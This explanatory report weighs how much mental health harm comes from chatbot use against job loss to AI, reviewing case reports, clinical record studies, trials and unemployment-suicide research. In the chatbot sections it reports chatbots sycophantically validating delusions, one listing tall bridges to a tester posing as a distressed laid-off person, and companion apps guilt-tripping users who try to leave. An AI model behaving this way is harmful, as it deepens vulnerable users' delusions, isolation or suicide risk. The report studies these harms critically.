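# AI and mental health: separating the effects of chatbot use from the effects of job loss

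## The question, the outcomes and how risk is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect people's mental health through their use of it and through its effect on their jobs. Discussions of "AI and mental health" often do not distinguish between the two. It is an open question how much of the harm each causes, and whether prevention should be based on those shares.

The two routes need separating because they call for different responses. Suppose a man spends months talking to a chatbot and comes to believe that the two of them have uncovered a plot. Now imagine a woman whose employer replaces her team with AI software, and who begins to think about suicide some months later. A newspaper could describe either case as mental health harm from AI. The company that built the chatbot might have changed how it responds to delusional talk, and the man's family or doctor might have noticed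 how he was using it. None of that would have helped the woman, who may never have used a chatbot. Her employer could have moved her to other work, and a government could have supported her income and job search.

The man resembles people in press reports, such as the father of three in Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) who came to believe he had found a serious threat to Canada's security. Cases like the woman's are easier to miss because patients may seek help for low mood or anxiety without mentioning the job loss behind it (*Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work*, Psychiatric Times, 2026). Patients may also not mention chatbot use. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, told Rodrigo that clinicians who do not ask about it are "flying blind".

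### The two pathways

The *interaction pathway* is harm or benefit to a person's mental health from their own use of an AI system, chiefly a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a possible mechanism for harm, a feedback loop in which the way a chatbot tends to respond and a vulnerable user's cognitive biases together strengthen a false belief. Such cases are called "AI psychosis", an informal label rather than a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during chatbot use. The definition includes benefit because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of therapeutic uses as well as psychological harm, though most of this evidence comes from small studies without long follow-up.

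The *labour-market pathway* is harm or benefit that reaches a person through AI's effect on jobs, pay or hiring, whether or not that person uses AI. Its central event is *displacement*, in which someone loses a job, or is not offered one, because AI does the work.

*Anticipatory harm* is the distress people feel when they expect AI to replace them but have not yet lost their jobs. It is a separate branch of the labour-market pathway because studies of unemployment do not measure this distress. Also, the workers who fear being replaced may far outnumber those who eventually are, or may be different workers.

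### Hard cases

If a graduate applies for forty entry-level jobs and gets none because employers have handed that work to AI, this is displacement, since the definition covers posts that never appeared. The cause is hard to verify because firms also stop recruiting when demand is weak or when employing people becomes more expensive, and a rejected applicant cannot see which reason applied.

The interaction pathway can also end in job loss. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports that affected people, or those close to them, sent to a support group, The Human Line Project. Lost jobs are among the common outcomes, but the reports come from a self-selected group and cannot show how often this happens. Losing a job because of delusions is not displacement, because AI did not take over the work. The job loss and any further distress it causes therefore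 belong to the interaction pathway. The same is true when an employee starts using a chatbot for work and later becomes delusional, even if the employer supplied the tool. Rodrigo notes that of nine people whom researchers interviewed about delusional spirals, more than half had first used chatbots for practical work tasks.

A worker worn down by AI monitoring fits the two pathways less well. Suppose software times every task in a warehouse and flags each pause. The worker does not use the software in any ordinary sense, and still has the same job at the same pay. If the resulting data leads to a pay cut or a dismissal, the labour-market pathway covers the harm from that. The strain of being watched falls outside both definitions, unless "AI's effect on jobs" includes the quality of work as well as whether people have it. That wider reading is defensible, but it would group monitoring with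 unemployment, and studies of people without work provide little evidence about people under surveillance at work. The narrower reading is safer, though it means the two pathways together do not cover all the harm AI might do to mental health.

The effects of job loss and chatbot use are hardest to separate when a laid-off person confides in a chatbot. Rodrigo describes a test in which researchers posed as someone who had just lost a job and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot expressed sympathy and then listed some. A real person in that position would have experienced both the job loss and the chatbot's response, and no definition can establish how much each contributed to the outcome. That depends on what would have happened if the same person had kept the job, or had received a better response.

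### How other writers draw the line

*AI and Mental Health* (Baber, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a commentary from a British research group, separates "harmful direct effects" from "knock-on effects". Its examples of direct effects include social media algorithms that lead users to material on self-harm, and chatbots that teenagers confided in before their suicides. The knock-on effects include job loss, fear of job loss, shrinking graduate recruitment and technostress (the strain of coping with new technology). The commentary adds that some knock-on effects may be beneficial, citing research on Chinese manufacturing that suggested better mental health where AI improved the work without displacing workers.

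This only roughly matches the division between the two pathways. Technostress from an AI tool that a worker personally uses would belong to the interaction pathway, but the monitored warehouse worker would probably fall under the knock-on effects, because Baber and colleagues count AI-driven pressure on staff there.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed that safety testing should cover three layers: a system's capabilities, its effects on the people who interact with it or are exposed to its output, and its impact on wider systems such as the economy, including labour markets. They consider the companies that build applications best placed to test the effects on people, and governments and other outside bodies best placed to test the impact on wider systems. This supports the point about different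 actors, although those who can evaluate a harm may not be able to prevent it.

Their layers are places to look for harm, and they do not correspond neatly to causes. If chatbots made a whole country slightly lonelier, the effect might show only at the systemic layer, even though every case came from a person's own chatbot use. Weidinger and colleagues call the boundaries between layers "gradual". When they surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023, they found few at the human interaction or systemic layers.

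Neither work measures how much of the harm comes from chatbot use and how much from job loss. Doing so would require choosing which outcomes to measure, then estimating how many people are exposed to each pathway and how much it changes their risk.

### Four outcomes

**Suicide** killed an estimated 727,000 people in 2021, about 1.1% of all deaths that year, according to the World Health Organization's *Suicide data*. For each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a notice from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives an age-adjusted global rate of 8.9 per 100,000. These figures are less certain than they look because only 86 of the 183 countries in the estimates had death records good enough to use directly, and officials often record suicides as accidents or as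 deaths of undetermined intent.

In **psychosis**, a person loses touch with reality, typically through hallucinations or delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. It occurs in several conditions, including bipolar disorder and severe depression, so it is more common than schizophrenia alone. Schizophrenia affected about 1 in 200 adults in 2021, according to WHO's *World mental health today* (2025). Someone whose delusions faded soon after they stopped using a chatbot would probably not be counted in that figure.

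**Substance use disorder** is drinking or drug-taking that a person struggles to control despite the damage it does. WHO's *Alcohol* (2024) estimates that 400 million people, or 7% of those aged 15 and over, had an alcohol use disorder in 2019. A briefing by the UN drugs office (UNODC), *A special event on the presentation of the 2026 World Drug Report* (2026), estimates that 63 million of about 331 million users of other drugs had a drug use disorder in 2024. Most people who use drugs therefore do not have a disorder, and heavier drinking after a layoff is not necessarily a disorder either.

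**Common mental disorders** are chiefly anxiety disorders and depression. In 2023, about 470 million people had an anxiety disorder (uncertainty range 361 to 597 million) and 236 million had major depression, according to *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026), from the Global Burden of Disease project. The age-adjusted rate of major depression rose by 24% in 2020, with the COVID-19 pandemic, and then barely changed through 2023. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, well after the 2020 increase. Anxiety disorders kept rising through 2023, but we can't tell from that trend alone what AI contributed.

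### Measuring risk

In an invented town of 10,000 workers, nobody is depressed at the start of the year. A thousand lose their jobs and 9,000 keep them. The table shows how many develop depression over the following year, first for everyone and then separately for those who had and had not been depressed before.

| | Lost job | Kept job |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) |
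| Earlier depression | 90 of 600 (15%) | 270 of 1,800 (15%) |
| No earlier depression | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 180 of 7,200 (2.5%) |

The *relative risk* is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. In the first row, it is 10% divided by 5%, or 2. A relative risk doesn't show how many more people are affected. Doubling a 5% risk of depression adds 5,000 cases per 100,000 people, while doubling the world's suicide rate would add about nine deaths per 100,000.

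Many studies report an *odds ratio* instead. Odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, so here the ratio is 100/900 divided by 450/8,550, or about 2.1. Researchers who start with a group of ill people and compare them with well people usually cannot calculate risks directly, but they can calculate an odds ratio. For a rare outcome such as suicide, the odds ratio and the relative risk are almost equal. For common outcomes, the difference is larger. If half of one group and a quarter of another report distress, the relative risk is 2 and the odds ratio is 3. Readers who mistake the odds ratio for the relative risk will then overestimate the effect.

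The *attributable fraction* is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, if the exposure is a cause. Had the thousand workers kept their jobs and faced the 5% risk, 50 of them would have become depressed instead of 100. So the fraction is half among those who lost their jobs, but only 50 of 550, or 9%, across the town. For a whole population the formula is

p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)],

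where p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. The proportion exposed matters a great deal. Something that raises risk by a tenth in half the population accounts for nearly 5% of cases, while something that triples it in one person out of a hundred accounts for about 2%. Any comparison of the two pathways has to reckon with this, because OpenAI alone reports more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, as Rodrigo notes. Even a very small average effect on users, good or bad, could involve a lot of people.

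All of this holds only if the exposure is a cause, and in the invented town job loss does not cause depression. Among workers with earlier depression, 15% became depressed whether or not they lost their jobs. Among the rest, 2.5% did either way. The relative risk within each group is therefore 1, and the true attributable fraction is zero. The risk appeared to double because people with earlier depression made up 60% of those who lost their jobs and only 20% of those who kept them. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome and so creates or distorts a link between them. The example uses deliberately extreme numbers so that confounding explains the whole doubling. A milder imbalance would explain only part of it.

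Research on unemployment calls the rival explanations *social causation*, in which losing work makes people ill, and *social selection*, in which people who are ill or becoming ill are more likely to lose work. The town is a case of pure selection, since a quarter of the workers with earlier depression lost their jobs, compared with about one in nineteen of the others. In real life, both can affect the same person, as when a layoff brings on a depression that makes it harder to find another job. Selection may have less effect on who loses work to AI, at least where an employer cuts a whole team regardless of anyone's health. It can still affect who stays unemployed, because healthier people may find new work sooner.

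Chatbot use raises the same difficulty. People who are already becoming unwell may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more hours with a chatbot, so heavy use may partly be an early sign of the illness. A link between heavy use and delusions would appear in the data whether the chatbot caused the delusions, worsened them or had no effect on them.

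## Harm that arises from using a chatbot

Accounts of chatbot-related delusions often begin with an ordinary task. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT for help with his son's assignment. Over three weeks, he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He also grew anxious and paranoid and had trouble sleeping and eating. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis.

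### How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

Psychiatrists' proposed explanation starts with what makes some users vulnerable. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs on very little evidence, and *Technological folie à deux* suggests that this could make them more susceptible to a chatbot's replies. Lonely or socially anxious people may be at risk because a chatbot won't reject them, so they may talk to it more and to other people less. Lack of sleep, stress and drug use can add to the danger.

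Chatbots tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already think. A model trained to earn high ratings can therefore end up validating users whether or not that is good for them, which is called sycophancy. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did. Chatbots also make things up, and an invented fact may fill a gap in a user's theory.

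Long conversations make this worse because a chatbot bases each reply on what has come before. If a user has written several pages about being followed, those pages influence the next answer, which influences what the user writes next. Memory features can carry some of this into later conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A test that checks one reply at a time could miss that drift.

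As the user becomes more certain of a belief, they may prefer talking to a chatbot that doesn't question it over friends and relatives who do. The user then sees less of the people most likely to challenge the belief. Apps built for companionship may strengthen this preference. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion.

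There is little evidence for the full loop. *Technological folie à deux* simulated it with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six response styles. Across 300 simulations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that the loop can occur in text, but not that people's beliefs change in the same way.

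Better evidence supports one of the steps, that chatbots respond badly to delusional statements. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users Psychotic Ideations* covers an experiment in which researchers gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version produced inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting. They had not tested the newest versions, which may do better. In later simulations, GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge delusional premises. How badly a chatbot responds therefore depends on the model, and findings about one version may not hold for the next.

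### Starting an illness, worsening it or becoming part of it

A chatbot can be involved in a psychotic illness without having caused it. Psychiatrists distinguish a *catalyst*, which brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, from an *amplifier*, which worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. They call a chatbot a *coauthor* if it helps to develop a harmful story through repeated exchanges. The chatbot can also simply be the *object* of a delusion. A patient might believe that ChatGPT is sending coded orders, as a patient in an earlier decade might have believed about the television.

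These categories matter for estimating harm because each implies a different outcome without the chatbot. If the chatbot was a catalyst, the person might have stayed well. If it amplified an illness, the illness would probably have been milder or shorter. If it was only the object of a delusion, the person might have been just as ill, with a different delusion.

It can be hard to tell what role a chatbot played in an individual case. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, during long chatbot conversations, that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. The chatbot looks like a catalyst, but she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*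 describes another case, in which clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, rather than the primary cause.

### What clinical records show

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to apply these categories in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received behavioural health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and then read the notes. This left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in unremarkable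 ways, such as looking up recipes.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the researchers classed 18 as amplifier cases, six as object cases, three as catalyst cases and none as coauthor cases. One patient fitted no category. In this group, chatbots seem mostly to have worsened symptoms that were already present or emerging. But the numbers are small, and the researchers note that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

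Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. However, a first episode of psychosis is not necessarily a first mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients did. Clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life when the psychosis is new, and so hear about chatbots more often.

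Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. The timing suggests a link to the model but doesn't establish one, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and others included suicidality, eating disorders and mania. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

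Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research group, believes the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what clinicians had written down. That is plausible, since nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots. But the study may also overstate the harm, because a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't establish that the patient would have been better without it. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a causal link.

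*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses 185 reports to The Human Line Project. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of them. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and in 47 cases the person believed that the AI was conscious. In about half of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 17% mentioned job loss, and four described a death by suicide.

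These reports seem to conflict with the Vanderbilt findings. The raters suspected a new mental illness in 45% of the reports and a worsening of an existing one in only 11%. Part of the explanation may be that relatives and friends were more likely than the affected people to describe a new illness, and their questionnaire did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people reporting their own experiences, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. The raters also often disagreed about whether an illness was new. The Vanderbilt team had medical records, so its finding that amplification is more common is probably more reliable, at least for people who reach psychiatric care. People who recover without seeing a doctor would not appear in its data.

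In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles they could code for severity, whereas delusions were the most common problem in the Danish records. Only one of 61 articles drew on police or medical documents. Journalists have good reason to report deaths, but the mix of cases in the press doesn't show how common each outcome is.

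### What OpenAI's weekly figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Technological folie à deux* gives a figure of 700 million weekly users for 2025. With that many users, these percentages would mean about 490,000 people in the first group and just over a million in each of the others. The groups can overlap, so adding the three numbers could count some people more than once.

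These large numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone who was already suicidal and told ChatGPT about it would be included in the 0.15% whether the conversation made things worse, had no effect or persuaded them to call for help. The figures also don't include a comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT. Psychosis is common enough that some users would show signs of it even if chatbots were harmless.

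The figures also depend on how well OpenAI's systems detect these signs. The company says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. When a condition is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. If 100 of a million users are psychotic, a test that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 people who are psychotic and about 1,000 who are not. The systems probably miss some real cases too, since they may not flag a man who calmly explains his new mathematics.

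The table sets OpenAI's estimates beside the hospital studies.

| Source | Who was counted | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients with psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | Behavioural health patients at one US centre | 40 months | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Patients whose mental health chatbot use seemed to harm | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | 33 months | 0.07% |
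| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Active ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Active ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Users with signs of heightened emotional attachment | Active ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.15% |

The two figures of 0.07% match only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years, and many of them may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users in one week, most of whom are not psychiatric patients. If different people showed the signs OpenAI counted each week, the share over a year would be much higher.

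Bergson and colleagues nevertheless say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's data, citing the 0.07% of users and a separate estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. This is a mistake, because a proportion of patients and a proportion of messages measure different things, and neither would confirm the other even if the numbers were identical.

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support also depend on definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". Both figures could be right because they describe different behaviours. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, about 35% said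 they used AI for mental health support at least once a week, and about 5.5% regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with it. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, so they may use AI more than other people. Even so, the survey suggests that such use is common, although it makes up a small share of all messages.

### Trials of everyday and companion use

Clinical records and chat data can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Randomised trials come closer because they randomly assign who uses one.

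The largest trial considered here doesn't quite show whether using a chatbot causes harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. It varied whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

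People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. This result comes from a randomised trial, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better or worse than not having one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that didn't use a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

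Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more. They also tended to have wanted more social contact to begin with. But the measure captured only the size of the effect, which could have been good or bad. The finding may help identify who is most affected by companion chatbots, but it is not evidence that the chatbots harm them.

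A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely relative to the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between being lonelier than 50% of people and being lonelier than 46%. They also spent time with more people in person. Their emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly.

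Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. So everyday use may slightly increase loneliness even among people who don't treat the chatbot as a companion. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used it for more hours a day did not.

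The result warrants caution because participants knew which group they were in, and people who rely heavily on chatbots may have been unwilling to give them up for $40 a week. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break ended, but only 442 people were still responding by then. Guingrich and Graziano's trial, with fewer than a third as many participants, could easily have missed an effect this small, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

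### Trials that found benefits

Some trials have found that chatbots help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to use Flourish, a wellness app, or to go without it. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app. Their sense of belonging also improved, while the other group's stayed about the same. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who hardly used it, so the results don't reflect only keen users.

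De Freitas, who has run some of the experiments on AI companions, reports that talking to one relieves loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In a separate trial, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

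*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which people benefited from a therapy chatbot whose language model had been specially trained to discuss mental health symptoms. That result may not apply to people who confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Østergaard is sceptical of the therapy trials so far and wants chatbots to meet the same standards as other treatments.

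### Surveys and longer follow-up

Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 US adults in spring 2025, about 10% of whom used AI every day. After adjustment for factors such as age and income, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. Because depression of that severity was common, affecting about a quarter of those who used AI less often, the relative risk is closer to 1.2. If AI caused all of that difference, daily use would account for about 2% of the cases.

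There is little reason to assume that AI caused all of the depression. Perlis and colleagues surveyed people at a single time, and they say their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more. They also did not adjust for employment, so a recent layoff could have contributed to both the depression and the AI use. Their most useful clue is that depression was linked to personal use of AI but not to use for work or school.

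The purpose of use also seemed to matter in *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students. How often students used AI was unrelated to their depressive symptoms. Those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more. Writing assistance was also linked to more symptoms, and more strongly than companionship was, so the difference between practical and social use doesn't fully explain the pattern.

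Following people over time helps show whether chatbot use or poor mental health came first, though sometimes only slightly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained more involved with the chatbots had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers think chatbots may be displacing human contact.

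That fits with what happened when Zhao and colleagues took chatbots away, but this evidence is weaker. Involvement at the start of the year predicted well-being at the end only indirectly, through involvement at the second survey, which the researchers measured at the same time as well-being and contact with other people. Someone might therefore have turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not take part in the second survey.

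A larger study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 people for 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. If so, loneliness could be both a cause and a result of chatbot use, much as vulnerability and delusions may reinforce each other.

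### Average effects and rare harms

The trials suggest that a few weeks of chatbot use has little effect, good or bad, on most people's mental health. The case reports describe people who lost their jobs, marriages or lives. Both could be accurate, because trials of this size are poor at detecting rare harms. If a chatbot triggered psychosis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants would most likely have no cases. Even if the trial had none, the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 330. Risks below that limit could still harm a great many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

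Case reports tend to leave out people who benefited, since nobody writes to a support group because a chatbot kept them from becoming ill. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said that the app had helped to prevent their suicide. These users may be wrong, as may families who blame a chatbot for a death. But if even a small fraction of the users are right, counting only the deaths would misstate the effect of chatbots on suicide.

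The interaction pathway could therefore seriously harm a few people while its net effect on the population is close to zero, or even beneficial. No existing study can settle this, because the trials are too small and too short to measure effects on suicide or psychosis, and the clinical records do not compare patients with similar people who never used a chatbot. The evidence supports a small effect of everyday use on loneliness, and there is a strong case that chatbots worsen some psychotic illnesses. However, there is not yet an estimate of relative risk for psychosis or suicide, which is needed to calculate an attributable fraction.

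## Job loss and suicide

Researchers have estimated the relative risk of suicide many times for unemployment and job loss, unlike for chatbot use. Their estimates range from a 15% increase to a fourfold increase. Much of this variation arises because studies differ in how they account for mental illness and how soon after the job loss they count deaths.

These studies concern factory closures, mass layoffs and recessions, mostly in rich countries and mostly before 2015. None isolates jobs lost to AI. Applying their results to those jobs means assuming that losing work to AI does about as much harm as losing it for other reasons.

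### People with and without work

Amiri pooled 54 studies in *Unemployment and suicide mortality, suicide attempts, and suicide ideation*. Unemployed people had 1.87 times the odds of dying by suicide, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.40 to 2.50. They also had 1.54 times the odds of attempting suicide and 1.94 times the odds of having suicidal thoughts.

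The figure of 1.87 probably overstates the effect of unemployment on suicide. Because of social selection, it includes people who lost their jobs because of depression, which might have led to suicide anyway. Mathieu, Treloar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors* that Amiri combined studies of different designs, so the result can only describe an association.

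Milner, Page and LaMontagne (2013), in *Cause and effect in studies on unemployment, mental health and suicide*, tried to remove this kind of selection. They pooled five cohort studies, which follow the same people over time, and chose ones in which the order of events was clear. Before adjustment for mental health, unemployed people had a relative risk of suicide of 1.58. After adjustment it was 1.15, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.30, so the data are just compatible with no effect. The review describes this as a reduction of about 37%, which understates the change, because the excess risk fell by nearly three-quarters, from 58% to 15%.

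But 1.15 may be too low. Suppose a healthy woman loses her job, becomes depressed and then dies by suicide. Her depression is a mediator, a step on the path from the job loss to her death. A study that adjusts for depression compares her with an equally depressed employed woman, so it leaves out the harm that the job loss did by making her depressed. Depression that began before the job loss can instead be a confounder. Many people will have had some of each, such as mild depression that became severe after a layoff. Milner and colleagues found that the original studies often left the timing unclear and gave no reason for their choice of adjustments.

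The true value could lie outside the range of 1.15 to 1.87, because mental illness is not the only possible source of error. Debt, divorce, heavy drinking and physical illness can also come before or after a job loss, and the two reviews pooled different studies.

The risk also seems to fall over time. *Long-Term Unemployment and Suicide* (Milner, Page and LaMontagne, 2013) pooled cohort studies from Sweden, Finland and Denmark. In studies that followed people for less than five years, those who had been unemployed had 2.5 times the suicide risk of employed people. In studies with 12 to 16 years of follow-up, they had 1.21 times the risk. People may adapt to being out of work, or the most vulnerable may die early in the follow-up period.

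The decline could also reflect how the studies were done. The longer studies adjusted for mental illness, which would have lowered their estimates even if the risk itself had not fallen. Most of the studies also gave little information about whether people stayed unemployed, and someone who was out of work at the start may have spent the next decade in a steady job.

The latest review, *Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* (2026), considered only studies that followed people over time or compared those who had died by suicide with others. It found a relative risk of suicide after job loss of 2.27, with a confidence interval of 1.12 to 4.61, so the true figure could be anything from a slight increase to more than a quadrupling. The reviewers had moderate certainty in this result. They had low certainty in a relative risk of 1.64 for job insecurity, meaning the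 fear or likelihood of losing one's current job. The relative risk for workplace bullying was 1.78, but the evidence was weaker still.

### Plant closures and mass layoffs

Studies of plant closures better isolate the effect of job loss. An employer who dismisses a few people may choose those who are often off sick, but when a whole plant closes, everyone loses their job whatever their health. If those workers then die by suicide more often than similar workers elsewhere, earlier illness is a less likely explanation. It could still explain some of the difference, because healthier people may leave a failing firm early, and failing firms may have had less healthy workers to begin with.

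Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, used Danish records to follow 33,070 men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. The men were aged 20 to 60, worked full time and had steady work histories. The comparison group was about 630,000 yearly records of similar men at workplaces that were neither shrinking nor about to close. Browning and Heinesen gave more weight to the comparison men who most resembled the laid-off men in age, pay, industry, local unemployment, past hospital admissions and many other ways. They used admissions from four to six years before the year of closure, because a firm's decline might have affected its workers' health in the three years before it closed.

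The table shows how many men per 100,000 had died by suicide at each point.

| By the end of | Men whose workplace closed | Comparison men | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of closure | 45 | 11 | 4.31 (1.64–11.37) |
| Fourth year | 106 | 57 | 1.86 (1.19–2.92) |
| Tenth year | 188 | 147 | 1.28 (0.95–1.72) |
| Twentieth year | 311 | 275 | 1.13 (0.87–1.47) |

The relative risk fell quickly, but the cumulative number of suicides remained higher among the men who lost their jobs, by 49 per 100,000 after four years and 36 per 100,000 after twenty. If the closures had only brought forward suicides that would soon have happened anyway, this gap should have closed. However, the fourfold risk in the year of closure is based on only 15 suicides, and chance could explain the gaps at ten and twenty years.

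Selection seems to have played only a minor part. Once the researchers accounted for a man's other characteristics, his earlier hospital admissions, including those for mental disorders, did not significantly predict whether he worked at a plant that was about to close. Weighting the comparison group lowered the relative risk of suicide over four years from 2.11 to 1.86, removing less than a quarter of the excess risk, whereas adjustment in Milner and colleagues' cohort studies removed nearly three-quarters. The difference probably arises partly because ordinary unemployment involves much more selection than plant closures do, and partly because the cohort studies adjusted away some of the real effect. Hospital records would have missed men with milder depression, but such men would distort the result only if they were more common at plants that later closed.

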